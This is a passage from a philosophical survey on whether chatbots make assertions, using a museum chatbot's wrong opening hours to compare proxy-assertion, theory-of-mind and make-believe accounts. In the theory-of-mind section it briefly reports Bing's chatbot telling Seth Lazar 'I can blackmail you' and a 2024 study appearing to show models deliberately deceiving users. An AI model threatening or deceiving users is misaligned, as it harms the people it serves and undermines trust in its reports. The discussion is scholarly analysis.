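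On Williams and Bayne's view, the museum's chatbot has at most proto-asserted that the museum is open on Mondays. It comes closer to asserting if it can explain where it got the hours and correct itself when the visitor mentions the sign on the door. The same is true of the general-purpose assistant, because these abilities don't depend on who deploys the system. But Williams and Bayne don't say how much each feature counts, so the visitor can't use their account to decide whether the chatbot came close enough to asserting for him to have a complaint against it.

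### Whether the answer depends on the theory

Leighton thinks much of the disagreement about chatbots comes from the theories of meaning that philosophers bring to it. Leighton asks in what sense chatbots take part in language at all, which is a broader question than whether they assert. Part of the answer is common to the theories. Chatbots are good at handling the connections that give a sentence its place in reasoning. For example, "The museum is open on Mondays" implies that the museum isn't closed all week and conflicts with "The museum opens only at weekends".

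The theories disagree about whether a chatbot's sentence is also about the actual museum. A follower of Grice would require a speaker with the right intentions, while others would require a suitable causal connection between the words and the museum. Leighton's minimal alternative requires only that people use the sentence in a practice where the facts can lead them to correct it, as when a visitor finds the door locked. The answer therefore depends on the framework one adopts. Leighton advises leaving that choice open and adding a requirement only if it helps explain something or serves a practical purpose.

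Leighton holds that current chatbots entirely lack responsibility for what they say, rather than making everything relative in the way described above. They adjust to norms without recognising themselves as bound by them, which Leighton considers a difference in kind. This conflicts with Williams and Bayne's view that chatbots may have the normative side of assertion in part. For example, a chatbot that says Sydney is the capital of Australia may apologise when corrected and agree that the capital is Canberra, then say Sydney again in a new conversation. Leighton doesn't think memory solves this, because retrieving an old statement isn't the same as treating it as one's own commitment.

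The repeated mistake isn't strong evidence by itself. A man with severe amnesia might say Sydney again the next day, and he would have asserted it both times. Leighton's case therefore depends on requiring self-awareness, and by Leighton's own method that requirement needs to be justified. The practical reason offered for it is that companies could escape blame if people mistook chatbots for responsible speakers. That's a good reason to be careful about whom we blame, but a weak reason to think the chatbot asserted nothing.

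In the museum case, Leighton's view implies that the chatbot produced a sentence the visitor could reason from, rely on and challenge, but that any commitment to its truth belongs to the people who built, deployed or used the chatbot.

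## The case that the company asserts through its chatbot

Perhaps the museum can answer for what its chatbot tells visitors, even if the chatbot can't. Organisations make nearly all their claims through other people, and the museum may have used its chatbot in much the same way to claim that it was open on Mondays. Philosophers call this proxy assertion. A principal asserts something through a proxy, who speaks on the principal's behalf. If chatbots are proxies, the museum made a claim to the visitor, whether or not its chatbot has beliefs or can take responsibility for anything.

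### How a spokesperson commits someone else

A man abroad can sell his house by giving someone power of attorney. When she signs the papers, he has sold the house. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* explains spokespersons the same way. In 2017 Barack Obama's spokesperson, Kevin Lewis, said that neither Obama nor any White House official under him had ever ordered surveillance of a US citizen. On Ludwig's account, Obama made that denial through Lewis.

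Ludwig uses chess to explain how one person's words can have this effect for another. The rules of chess fix how a rook moves, but they don't pick out the object that is to be the rook. Almost anything will do if both players treat it as one. Similarly, a spokesperson has her role because people accept that she has it, and her official statements count as her principal's for the same reason. Ludwig's conditions are:

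- The principal has authorised her to speak on his behalf.
- The audience understands and accepts the general practice of speaking through spokespersons, including how principals appoint them.
- The audience knows that the principal has authorised this particular person.

When a spokesperson speaks in her role, she commits her principal as if he had said it himself. He may be asleep or dead at the time, because he did his part when he appointed and instructed her.

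Ludwig thinks that, strictly speaking, the principal doesn't assert anything, because one can't assert something through another agent. Asserting "through a spokesperson" is a different act with the same social effect. The spokesperson doesn't assert in her own voice either. A spokesman once said on Richard Nixon's behalf that nobody had put a certain decision before Nixon. If that was false and Nixon knew it, the dishonesty was Nixon's, whatever the spokesman privately believed.

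Organisations complicate this because, on Ludwig's view, a group may not be an agent that could have spoken for itself. A group that speaks through a spokesperson commits itself to treating what she says as settled when it plans what to do. It can do this sincerely even if no member believes what she says. Ludwig imagines a chess club that will meet in the library if the location is central, the time convenient and the facilities adequate. A different third of the members rejects each condition, so each condition passes with a two-thirds majority. The club can sincerely announce that the library meets all its conditions, even though no member thinks it does. So the museum could claim to be open on Mondays even though none of its staff believe it.

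Many spokespersons also have to improvise. Ludwig suggests that the principal asserts only what he intended to convey, or what follows straightforwardly from it. In a 2015 interview about defeating Islamic State, Marie Harf of the US State Department said "I think there's a few stages here". One could report that the administration claimed to have a plan with several stages, but not that it claimed Harf thought so. A principal may disavow anything that clearly goes against his instructions, and any detail more specific than what he had in mind. He may also adopt such statements afterwards. In many settings, his silence counts as adopting them if he clearly knows what the spokesperson said and has had the chance to object.

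### Machines as proxies

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, applied the idea to programs that turn data into sentences, well before modern chatbots. He coined the term "speech actant" for an original source of messages, whether human or not. A speech actant has to meet five conditions:

- The content and force of its messages are due to it, and depend on its own inferences and handling of language.
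- It actively delivers the messages.
- It is usually sensitive to what makes an utterance a good one in its context, such as relevance.
- When it presents something as true, it usually responds to the evidence, to the truth, and to its own related representations and behaviour.
- Its messages could be insincere, in the sense of departing by design from the norms of assertion.

As an example of insincerity, Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops.

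He thought that existing programs substantially met these conditions. Google Maps, for example, could give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no one had ever considered. But he excluded translation software because it only passes on messages that someone else has composed. By that standard, the museum's chatbot is just a medium when it repeats the museum's web page, but it contributes something of its own when it guesses.

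These programs couldn't clearly supply the force of a claim, and Nickel found it "absurd" to hold a computer accountable for an assertion. He therefore attributed the content to the machine and the force to a person or company. He compared this to a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the exact price or remember the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa needs to speak well enough to buy flour, but if she does the job adequately, Bart has to explain the purchase.

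Nickel suggests assigning responsibility to whoever deploys the machine. But he allows that it may lie "with nobody at all", and he expects laws and institutions to settle part of the question. He foresaw that a company selling plane tickets through a dialogue system might disown the agreements it reached on a day when its prices were out of date. (Air Canada later tried to disown what its website's chatbot had told a customer.)

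Wanting someone to be responsible doesn't show that anyone made a claim. People can be responsible for things they didn't do, as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite. To show that the company is making an assertion, the proxy view needs something like Ludwig's conditions, under which the company has arranged for the machine's words to count as its own.

In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) start with the example of a Missouri taxpayer who has paid $1,234 but owes $1,432. A tax official writes on the state's behalf to ask for the other $198. They argue that the official doesn't need the nested intentions that Grice thought speakers must have, as long as the state has authorised him and he stays within its existing commitments. A state that taxes income at 6 percent is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, but it makes the demand only when somebody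 acts for it.

They then imagine two machines. Traffic I automatically sends a letter to a driver whom its cameras recorded at 100 km/h in an 80 km/h zone, telling him to pay €50. RobotCop patrols the roadside, predicts where accidents are likely, asks speeding drivers about their circumstances, and decides between a warning and a fine of up to €20. Green and Michel doubt that Traffic I asserts anything, but they think RobotCop would, on behalf of the police department. Their argument has three requirements:

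- The machine acts as a proxy, and its designers built it to convey the information in its sentences.
- What it conveys falls within its principal's existing commitments.
- It has objectives in communicating, though these needn't include Grice's further aim of getting the hearer to recognise them.

Green and Michel argue that a machine has objectives if it represents how the world is to be changed, has enough complexity and perceptual ability for us to credit it with concepts, and draws inferences from what it represents. It needn't be conscious. They claim only that such a machine is technologically possible.

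They ask whether the *machine* performs a speech act on someone's behalf. Whether the principal has made a claim matters more to the museum visitor, and may be easier to establish. A driver who gets Traffic I's letter, which ends with the municipality's name, will surely take the municipality to be telling him that he owes €50, and he needn't care whether the computer has objectives.

Arora (2024) also treats machine utterances as proxy assertions, made on behalf of a machine's designers or deployers. As Williams and Bayne point out, Arora's account includes talking clocks and thermometers. In the museum's case, it leaves open whether the assertion is made on behalf of the company that designed the model or the museum that deployed it.

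### Who the principal is

Williams and Bayne object that a typical conversation with a chatbot has no clear principal. Lisa speaks for Bart, but it's hard to say whom a general-purpose assistant speaks for. Its user can't be the principal, because he isn't telling himself the museum's hours, though he would be asserting them to a friend if he copied the answer into an email. The museum can't be the principal either, even if the assistant retrieved its web page, since nobody there authorised the assistant to speak for it.

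The remaining candidate is the developer, which has no connection with the museum. A company can still make claims about another organization's opening hours. The publisher of a guidebook, for example, claims that the museum is open on Mondays if the book lists it as open then. But the publisher puts the listing forward as its own information. Whether a developer does the same with its assistant's answers depends on how it presents them.

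Supporters of the proxy view could accept that it covers only chatbots that work for somebody. Williams and Bayne reply that it would then leave out the general-purpose chatbots that first made chatbot assertion seem plausible. This is a good objection to the proxy view as a theory of all chatbots, but it doesn't count against the view in the museum's case.

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a single device can be a company's proxy for some purposes but not for others. If someone orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But if a more advanced Alexa, which learns from its owner, wrongly says that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to hold Amazon responsible for that statement, although Amazon would be responsible if the product were defective.

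He explains this by saying that the device is still learning, so its maker can't control what it says. But a principal probably doesn't need that much control, since press secretaries sometimes surprise the people they speak for. A simpler explanation is that Amazon has set Alexa up to take orders on Amazon's behalf but hasn't clearly committed to describing the weather through it. If so, the general-purpose assistant might also be a proxy for its developer on a few subjects, such as subscription prices.

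### Authorising sentences that nobody has read

Even where there is an obvious principal, as with the museum, nobody there has seen the chatbot's sentence about Mondays. Williams and Bayne describe the police department in Green and Michel's example as taking an attitude of "blanket endorsement" towards its machine's outputs. It's questionable whether endorsing all the outputs amounts to asserting each one. A woman who says that everything in an encyclopedia is true has committed herself to its entry on otters, but she hasn't told anyone anything about otters.

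Green and Michel themselves draw a similar distinction. Someone who asserted in October 2020 that Biden would tackle the pandemic if he won became committed, once he had won, to the claim that he would tackle it, but it doesn't follow that she asserted that claim. Sparrow et al. (2025) warn in *The Testimony Gap* that the use of AI could lead to people being held responsible for claims they never asserted.

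The best reply is that authorising a speaker differs from endorsing a set of sentences. Ludwig mentions spokespersons with authority to make policy for a group. Such a spokesperson can commit the group to something it never intended, much as someone with general power of attorney can commit the person who granted it. If the museum has given its chatbot such authority over questions about visiting, the museum asserts every claim the chatbot produces on that subject, including those nobody foresaw.

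The extent of this authority is less clear when the answer is wrong. Green and Michel require a proxy to stay within its principal's existing commitments. Read strictly, this would mean the museum never claimed to be open on Mondays, because it planned to be closed. But then hardly any mistake by a proxy would be the principal's claim. Green and Michel can't intend that, since they say a tax official who manipulated the figures would have lied on behalf of Missouri. It seems better to limit a proxy's authority by subject, so that a wrong answer about opening hours is the museum's claim but a remark about the best diet for cats isn't.

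On Ludwig's account, the museum could still disavow the answer if it had given the chatbot the correct hours. But the visitor can't see what the museum told the chatbot, and until the museum disavows the answer, he has every reason to treat it as the museum's own statement. If staff learn that the chatbot keeps telling people to come on Mondays but don't correct it, a later disavowal will be much less credible.

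### Conduits and spokespersons with discretion

Williams and Bayne's other objection, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, applies even to chatbots with a clear principal. Some proxies only relay a message, like a person who reads out someone else's script. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, gives the example of a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson, who presumably has no say in how to put it. Other proxies have discretion to interpret what their principal thinks. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that these proxies make their own assertions about what the principal believes, and that others can sanction them for getting it wrong.

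A chatbot that composes its own answers seems to do more than relay the company's words. But if it is a proxy with discretion, it needs the understanding, attitudes and relation to norms that the proxy view was supposed to make unnecessary. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to generate proxy assertions, but deny that the systems themselves assert.

Ludwig disagrees with them about discretion. He holds that a spokesperson who chooses her own words still isn't asserting in her own voice when she represents her principal. But he also requires her to use those words with an intended meaning, and he counts her as sincere only if she believes she is conveying what her principal wants. A chatbot without intentions or beliefs can't fill that role.

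Ludwig's framework also leaves room for an organisation to give its chatbot's *sentences* the standing of its own statements without making the chatbot a spokesperson. A banknote has no intentions, but it counts as money because people accept notes of its kind from an official mint as money. Similarly, if a museum's ticket machine prints "Valid until 6 pm", the museum has told the visitor how long he can stay, although the machine has no discretion and no member of staff chose the time on that ticket. The museum arranged in advance for whatever the machine prints to count as its statement.

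A chatbot's sentences could have the same standing, even though their wording is far less predictable. This view avoids having to class the chatbot as a conduit or a spokesperson, but the sentences have that standing only if the organisation and the public accept the arrangement. They plainly accept it for ticket machines, but practice with chatbots is still unsettled, and some companies have tried to shape it in writing.

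### What developers say about their chatbots' answers

OpenAI warned users in the terms of use that took effect in December 2024 that ChatGPT's output could be wrong and might not represent OpenAI's views, and told them not to rely on it as their only source of facts. Anthropic's consumer terms contain a similar warning. If a company announced that an employee's statements might not represent its views, we would hardly consider her its spokesperson. These warnings are therefore good evidence that neither company has authorised its assistant to speak for it on every subject.

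Disclaimers in the terms of use aren't conclusive evidence that the company isn't asserting what its chatbot says. Many users never read the terms, and a company can hardly invite people to ask its product questions and then withdraw the invitation in the small print. But the invitation is to use the product, and a company can sell a useful source of information without vouching for each thing people learn from it.

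Both companies also publish rules on honesty, which might seem to support the opposite conclusion. In the January 2026 version of its constitution, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic asked Claude to basically never lie or actively deceive anyone. It applied this norm to "sincere assertions" and exempted things like role-play and persuasive writing that a user has requested. OpenAI likewise told its models not to mislead users by default in the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, its rules for model behavior.

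An organization can set a standard for statements without making those statements itself. A university forbids its researchers to fabricate results, but it doesn't assert what they publish. Both companies also wrote their rules as though the *model* were making the statements. This wording fits better with the view that chatbots make assertions than with the view that companies do, though "never lie" may just be a convenient way to describe the outputs a company wants to train for. The companies have taken responsibility for a general policy but not for individual answers.

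Developers benefit from this distance. Ludwig notes that vagueness about what a spokesperson may say lets her principal edit the official record afterwards. Similarly, a developer can advertise how much its assistant knows, then point to its terms when an answer is wrong.

### The museum's two visitors

The visitor who used the museum's own chatbot has a fairly strong case that the museum told him it was open on Mondays. The museum put the chatbot on its website to answer such questions, and he could reasonably take the answers to be the museum's. The case is strongest if the chatbot repeated an outdated page, since the museum had already made that claim in writing. If the chatbot guessed, his case depends on whether the museum had given it general authority to speak on the subject. A notice beside the chat window asking visitors to check the hours elsewhere would weaken his case, though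 a clerk who says "We're open, but do check the sign" has still said that the museum is open.

The visitor who asked the general-purpose assistant can't complain to the museum, which had no part in the exchange. He also has little reason to think that the developer claimed anything about Mondays, since it issued warnings and gave no sign of vouching for the museum's hours. Under the proxy view, he can't point to anyone who made the claim, so if anyone did, it was the chatbot itself.

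## The case that nobody asserts

If the general-purpose assistant can't assert anything either, then nobody told the second visitor that the museum was open on Mondays. Most arguments for this conclusion rest on the premise that asserting requires something chatbots lack. Philosophers disagree about whether that is the ability to decide what to say, an understanding of other minds, respect for the hearer, or personhood.

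Such arguments show only that the chatbot itself asserts nothing. A ticket machine also lacks all of these things, yet the museum still tells people something through it. The arguments therefore matter most for the general-purpose assistant, which has no obvious principal. They are also compatible with the chatbot's sentence having a meaning, which Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*.

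### Deciding what to say

Bernard Williams's remark about machines amounts to the argument that they don't assert, because asserting takes a decision to say what one does or doesn't believe, and machines don't make such decisions. Mallory (2023) explains in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* that, on this view, a speaker can be sincere only if she could have chosen to be insincere. A museum clerk who wants a quiet Monday could tell visitors that the museum is closed, so when she truthfully says that it's open, she has chosen not to lie.

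A chatbot may have something like the beliefs that this requires. Marks and Tegmark (2024), whose work Williams and Bayne describe, found patterns in the internal activity of two language models that tracked whether a sentence was true. When they shifted the activity along those patterns, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. So a chatbot could perhaps output "The museum is open on Mondays" while its internal state marked the sentence as false. That mismatch wouldn't show that the chatbot had decided to output a falsehood, because sampling could produce the same mismatch just by picking an improbable word, which would be more like a slip of the tongue than a lie.

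The argument therefore depends on whether asserting requires a decision, and Freiman and Miller deny that it does. Nickel agrees with Williams about insincerity, but in Nickel's coffee-shop example only the engineers decide to mislead anyone.

Williams and Bayne also cite Gubelmann (2024), who argues that artefacts can't perform speech acts because they have no goals of their own. A speech act, like any act, requires an intention, and having intentions requires such goals. Gubelmann draws on Kant's contrast between organisms and artefacts: even a very simple organism works to maintain itself, whereas an engineered mechanism has only the goals people gave it.

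Hardly anyone would deny that speech acts are acts, but the premise that intentions require goals of one's own is controversial. Green and Michel require only objectives, which a machine's designers can supply. Self-maintenance also seems an odd requirement. If engineers gave the assistant a way to repair its servers and pay for its own electricity, its sentence about Mondays wouldn't obviously become a claim.

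Van Woudenberg and colleagues (2024), whom Williams and Bayne cite alongside Gubelmann, also argue that chatbots don't assert, because chatbots lack intentions. The same argument can be made by saying that a chatbot's answer has no author, since a text has an author only if somebody meant something by it, and nobody meant anything by the answer. This isn't a separate reason, because we would need to know whether the chatbot meant anything before we could decide whether it was an author in this sense.

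### Whether chatbots understand other minds

Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, takes no stand on whether language models have intentions. He argues that they can't have intentions *about other minds*, which asserting requires. "Theory of mind" is the psychologists' term for the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to people and to predict from these what they will do. His argument runs:

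1. A system can't learn what causes what from statistical associations alone. It has to start with some assumptions about causes.
2. Standard language models learn from statistical associations and start with no such assumptions, so they don't understand causation.
3. Theory of mind is a theory about causes, made up of claims such as that fear makes people flee.
4. So language models have no theory of mind, and no concept of belief or intention.
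5. To perform a speech act, a speaker must intend to affect the hearer's mind, partly by getting the hearer to recognise that intention.
6. So language models perform no speech acts.

The first two premises come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Tiehen illustrates them with church records from Murcia, in Spain, for the years 1600 to 1836. The probability of rain on a given day was 71 percent higher if the local church had prayed for it in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that drought leads people to pray, and that the weather conditions behind a drought also tend to bring rain later. But the records also fit the explanation that prayer brings rain, and more records of the same kind would still fit both. In Pearl's notation, *P*(rain | prayer) is greater than *P*(rain), but it doesn't follow that *P*(rain | *do*(prayer)) is, where *do* means that somebody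 makes the praying happen rather than just observing it.

Tiehen then imagines that the church uses a chatbot to answer prayer requests on social media. The chatbot might learn to produce "Please God, make it rain" whenever someone mentions a drought, just as a human employee would. He calls it a "prayer parrot" and thinks it still wouldn't be praying, because it has no idea that anyone might understand its words and act on them.

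He largely takes Pearl's view for granted, though he acknowledges that some researchers disagree with it. One reason for doubt is that a language model's training text, unlike the church records, contains reports of experiments and people's conclusions about causes, quite possibly including the economists' explanation of the rain. Pearl's supporters can reply that the model learns only which words appear together. In the Murcia case the problem was that the data didn't contain the answer, whereas this reply raises a more general doubt about whether learning how people use words can ever amount to understanding what they are talking about.

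Tiehen also leaves the fifth premise largely undefended. He is willing to replace intentions with objectives, and to say that speakers give hearers reasons for belief rather than causing it, but he still requires speakers to represent other people's mental states. He accepts that chatbots might still assert if asserting is just expressing a belief and doesn't require thinking about anyone's beliefs. He suggests that they might be capable of Williams and Bayne's proto-assertion but not of assertion proper. Anyone who accepts an account based on rules, commitments or functions can also reject this premise, depending on the details.

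### What tests of theory of mind show

Psychologists often test children's theory of mind with stories about false beliefs. In one version for language models, Alice puts a photo in a shared folder, and Bob moves it without telling her. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look in the original folder. Tiehen reports several such results. Kosinski (2023) found that GPT-4 matched six-year-olds on these tasks. Strachan and colleagues (2024) found leading models at or above human level on everything they tested except recognising a faux pas. Street and colleagues (2024) used questions with six layers of mental states, about what one person thinks another wants a third to believe, and so on. GPT-4 answered 93 percent correctly, compared with 82 percent for people.

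Tiehen admits that these results would defeat his argument if we took them at face value, since six-year-olds plainly make assertions. He replies that language models may pass the tests in a different way. People can't see someone else's pain or belief, so they infer it as the hidden cause of what that person does. But the *words* "pain" and "belief" appear in text, so a model can learn how they go together with words for behaviour and answer the questions without inferring a hidden cause.

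The same reply applies to a more recent test. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) tested several families of models on what a speaker called Robin may say. Most of the judgments from the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models were a better fit for the rule that one may say only what one believes than for a rule that allows anything true or anything one has good evidence for. In one scenario, Robin has engineering evidence that a skywalk is safe but doesn't believe it. A rule requiring only evidence would let her say "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe it", which philosophers call Moore's paradox. All but one of the models in these families ruled it out.

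The models' judgments therefore depend on what Robin believes as well as on the facts and her evidence. But people rarely write that something is true and that they don't believe it, and Tiehen could say that the models have picked up this pattern. He could say something similar about any written test, because every such test consists of words. This makes the first part of his reply very hard to refute, so the question depends more on what models do outside tests.

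Tiehen expects anything with a theory of mind to use it all the time. It would threaten people, plead with them, ask unprompted questions and trade useful information for things it wanted. He isn't impressed by a February 2023 exchange in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the philosopher Seth Lazar "I can blackmail you", because nothing followed. But he says regular lying or blackmail in pursuit of a goal would be far better evidence than any test score. He adds that a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues may be relevant, since it appears to show models deliberately deceiving their users.

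Tiehen's examples of behaviour all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer systems could easily overturn this part of his case. He may also be looking at the wrong kind of behaviour. Most people use their understanding of other minds more for ordinary explanation than for blackmail. If a visitor seems to have confused two museums with similar names, and a chatbot clears up the confusion before giving the opening hours, it at least appears to be using an understanding of what the visitor believes. Tiehen would need to explain this by word statistics too.

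### Respect for the hearer

Almotahari denies that chatbots cooperate with their hearers and supports this with an argument about respect. Ordinary use of the word "cooperate" doesn't settle the question, since people also say that a printer is cooperating, so he asks what we would owe chatbots if they were cooperative speakers.

Almotahari calls a cooperative speaker's concern with what her hearer is trying to find out "discursive respect". He takes the general idea of respect from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who points out that it need not be moral. For example, a boxer respects his opponent's left hook. But when two people depend on each other's cooperation, anyone who receives such respect without returning it is taking advantage of the other, which Almotahari calls "mooching".

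Almotahari then says that a man who walks away from a clerk mid-sentence owes her an explanation or an apology, but owes a chatbot nothing if he closes the browser tab while it is still answering. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no discursive respect for the man, since otherwise the man would have owed it some in return. He concludes that chatbots aren't cooperative speakers and so can't assert, because he thinks asserting requires an ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do.

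We should probably agree that the man owes the chatbot nothing, but the reason may instead be that rudeness can't hurt it. Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect only to something that disrespect can harm, for example by making it feel small. A system might then give exactly the right weight to a visitor's question and still have no claim to good manners. Almotahari would say that such a disposition isn't respect and doesn't have the same significance. But he introduced respect to explain how hearers gain knowledge from cooperative speakers. That explanation needs a speaker who tries to get things right for the hearer, and it's hard to see why she must also be someone the hearer could insult.

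Almotahari's conclusion is also limited to a technical sense of "assertion", which picks out a particular way of passing on knowledge. He doesn't object to saying that very young children make assertions in the everyday sense, even though they can't be cooperative speakers. So someone could accept his argument and still say that the assistant asserted, in the everyday sense, that the museum was open.

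### Personhood and loose talk

In *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?* (2025), the computational linguist David Schlangen starts from the fact that conversations with chatbots feel real and yet somehow weird. He argues that language models don't assert, because assertion requires personhood and language models aren't persons.

He supports the first premise with the idea, familiar from Brandom, that an asserter commits herself to justifying her claim. Breaking the commitment has consequences for her, ranging from someone's mild annoyance to the loss of her freedom. Schlangen holds that if nothing can happen to the one who breaks a commitment, it isn't a commitment. A person has reasons to care what happens to her, because she is a single living being who can't come back once she has died. A chatbot runs in many copies, belongs to a company, and can return from a backup. (Butlin and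 Viebahn's requirement in *AI assertion* that asserters be open to sanction is closely related.)

He concludes that chatbots can produce only "loose talk". He calls what they do *assertion′*, to distinguish it from assertion. Both can lead a hearer to believe something, but only assertion entitles the hearer to believe it on the basis of the speaker's commitment. Suppose the second visitor tells his sister that the museum is open on Mondays, and she asks how he knows. If he had heard it from a clerk, he could refer her to the clerk. If he heard it from the assistant, he is left "holding the buck" and has to justify the claim himself, which he probably didn't expect.

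Others have reached similar conclusions from related premises. Sparrow et al. draw on Brandom's view that only moral agents can assert. If machines aren't moral agents, their outputs have no responsible speaker and can't give us reasons for belief in the way that testimony does. The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that we want people who assert things in public to stake some of their reputation, so it matters how a text was produced, even if another process could have produced the same words.

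Schlangen notes that someone who is certain that chatbots assert could reverse his argument, keeping the premise that assertion requires personhood and concluding that chatbots are persons. More likely, she would give up the premise. Organisations are a reason to do so, since a museum makes claims but isn't a living being. Schlangen answers that a company's legal personhood ultimately rests on the responsibility of natural persons, such as its chief executive. That seems right, but it means that words can carry a commitment even when the thing producing them has nothing to lose, provided that somebody takes responsibility for it, as the museum may for its chatbot.

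Schlangen also says that his argument works at least for theories that define assertion by commitments or rules. It has less force against theories that define assertion by its function.

### The chatbot as a prop

Even if chatbots don't assert, people still ask them questions, thank them, argue with them, and seem to learn from them. Mallory calls the difficulty of explaining this the problem of bot speech. He thinks that chatbot outputs are meaningless on nearly every major theory of meaning, yet people treat them as meaningful, and it's sometimes reasonable to trust them more than one would trust a person. He proposes that users are playing a game of make-believe, as an alternative to saying that they are deluded.

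He borrows the theory of make-believe from the philosopher Kendall Walton. When children pretend that the floor is lava, it is *fictional* that the floor is lava, which means that the players are to imagine that it is. A prop is an object whose real features help determine what the players are to imagine. An object can be a prop even if nobody made it for that purpose, as when an actor playing Brutus uses a banana as a dagger. Walton also discusses cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears. A hiker could read and enjoy the story while knowing that nobody wrote it.

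On Mallory's view, a chatbot's text is a prop of this kind. When the assistant displays "The museum is open on Mondays", the user is meant to imagine that someone has told him so. This imagined speaker is a fictional character, distinct from the software. The character of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, for example, has stayed the same while the software behind it has changed.

Mallory's main example is ELIZA, in its role as a therapist called DOCTOR. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. He concluded that even short exposure to a simple program could cause delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory points out that if she had been deluded, she would also have had to believe that she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, and that it was mostly interested in her relationships.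 She might have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory grants that, unlike Weizenbaum, he wasn't there, but he thinks it's more likely that she wanted some privacy while she typed about personal matters, as someone might prefer not to have a colleague watching while she cries at a play.

Almotahari uses the same idea to explain why some people feel they should be polite to chatbots. Players who are fond of animals can be uncomfortable when a video game rewards them for hurting a virtual dog. They know there is no dog, but the pretence affects their feelings.

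Pretence can also be a way of learning about the real world. Mallory takes an example from Walton, the remark that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot. Nobody thinks that Italy is a boot, but a listener who imagines it as one learns where Crotone is. If a woman tells a friend "Siri says the film is on at 8", Mallory thinks her remark is literally false, because Siri says nothing. Her friend disregards the false assumption that Siri is a speaker and keeps the information about the film. He learns when the film is on only if Siri's output is reliable, so he would learn nothing about it from a Ouija board, even though a Ouija board can be a prop in the same sort of game.

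### Whether users are pretending

The obvious difficulty is that most users don't seem to be pretending. Petruzella (2026) observes that in many areas we treat AI outputs as testimony: we judge whether they are true, challenge them, accept corrections from them and cite them as sources. The second visitor planned a day out around the assistant's answer, and if asked whether he was playing a game, he would presumably have said no.

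Mallory can reply that all this behaviour fits within the game. Somebody who buys a ticket from an automated booking system knows that he isn't talking to a person, but plays along to get his ticket. Mallory accepts that some people really are deluded, such as those who argue with a Twitter bot believing it's human. But he thinks that either humanity is suffering from mass delusion or people are mostly make-believing, and he finds the second more plausible.

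A user may also never have considered whether the chatbot is a speaker, and so may neither believe that it is nor pretend so. A man who remarks that a clock says ten past three doesn't seem to be imagining that the clock is speaking. He just knows that such clocks are usually right, and a user could treat a chatbot in the same way. A user who believes, with Cappelen and Dever, that chatbots literally answer questions isn't pretending either. Mallory would have to say that this user is mistaken, and whether that is so depends on the arguments against chatbot speech, not on make-believe.

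Fictionalism therefore gives little independent reason to think that chatbots assert nothing. It explains how intelligent people could talk to chatbots as they do even if chatbots assert nothing, and it probably describes some conversations well, especially playful ones.

### The comparison with calculators

Mallory also applies his view to pocket calculators. A calculator has no intentions and doesn't know the number system, so by the usual arguments the marks on its display should be meaningless. But nobody could use it without reading those marks as numerals. He thinks users play a game in which they ask it questions and it answers. A user who turns the calculator upside down to see what words it can spell is playing a different game, in which the same marks mean something else.

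Williams and Bayne object that Mallory's account puts chatbots on a level with calculators. It treats modern chatbots as only more effective props, they say, when chatbots are closer to being human-like speakers, "not just in appearance, but in substance". They also worry about Mallory's comparison between chatbots and scientific models, which some philosophers treat as games of make-believe too. If all scientific models are fictional in the same sense, it's unclear what is left of the distinction between literal and fictional asserters.

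The worry about scientific models seems answerable. A physicist may imagine a frictionless pendulum, but real pendulums still exist. Similarly, we could use make-believe to think about both people and chatbots even if only the people assert.

Mallory can agree that a chatbot differs in substance from a calculator. He separates what a neural network represents internally from whether its text means anything. He points out that a parrot's brain can represent things without its speech having any content. So he could accept that Marks and Tegmark found states that track truth, and that calculators have nothing comparable. He denies only that having such states makes a modern chatbot's *speech* any more real than an older one's.

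This is a good reply, but Williams and Bayne are right that a difference in substance can matter. Sherlock Holmes doesn't become more real when an author describes him better, but a chatbot will at some point be more than a convincing character if engineers keep adding the abilities that people use when they assert. Mallory himself applies his theory only to the chatbots that existed when he wrote, in 2023, and allows that later systems might have intentions or follow conventions. He would then need to say whether a system with only some of these abilities is partly asserting, and he can't settle that by appealing to make-believe.

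*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) discusses Ruyant's (2026) version of the view, which adds another limit. Ruyant holds that a language model represents a class of appropriate ways of using language, and that its outputs are props in a game of make-believe. But he thinks this is true only to the extent that the system doesn't learn directly from the world. His account may therefore fit a model less well if it is trained partly on images, or on whether its programs run.

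### Learning from something that isn't a claim

If nobody asserted that the museum was open, could a visitor still have learned it from the assistant if it had been true? People often learn things from sources that make no claims. A father can learn from a thermometer that his daughter has a fever, because it would have shown a lower number if she had been well. He needs the thermometer to work and some reason to think that it does, but it doesn't have to mean anything by 38.2°C.

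Mallory explains calculators in the same way. Their results are trustworthy because their inputs and outputs correspond reliably to those of mathematical functions. His later *Large Language models are stochastic measuring devices* (2025) compares language models to instruments in its title. "Stochastic" means involving chance, which suits a system that samples its words.

It's less clear what a language model measures. Mallory suggested in 2023 that a model can represent different things for different users, such as patterns of words in its training text or the world in which people wrote that text. Someone who wants to know whether the museum is open has to infer facts about the world from those patterns. The answer "open" is evidence of what the model's text and instructions make probable, which is evidence about the museum only if the text is a good guide to it.

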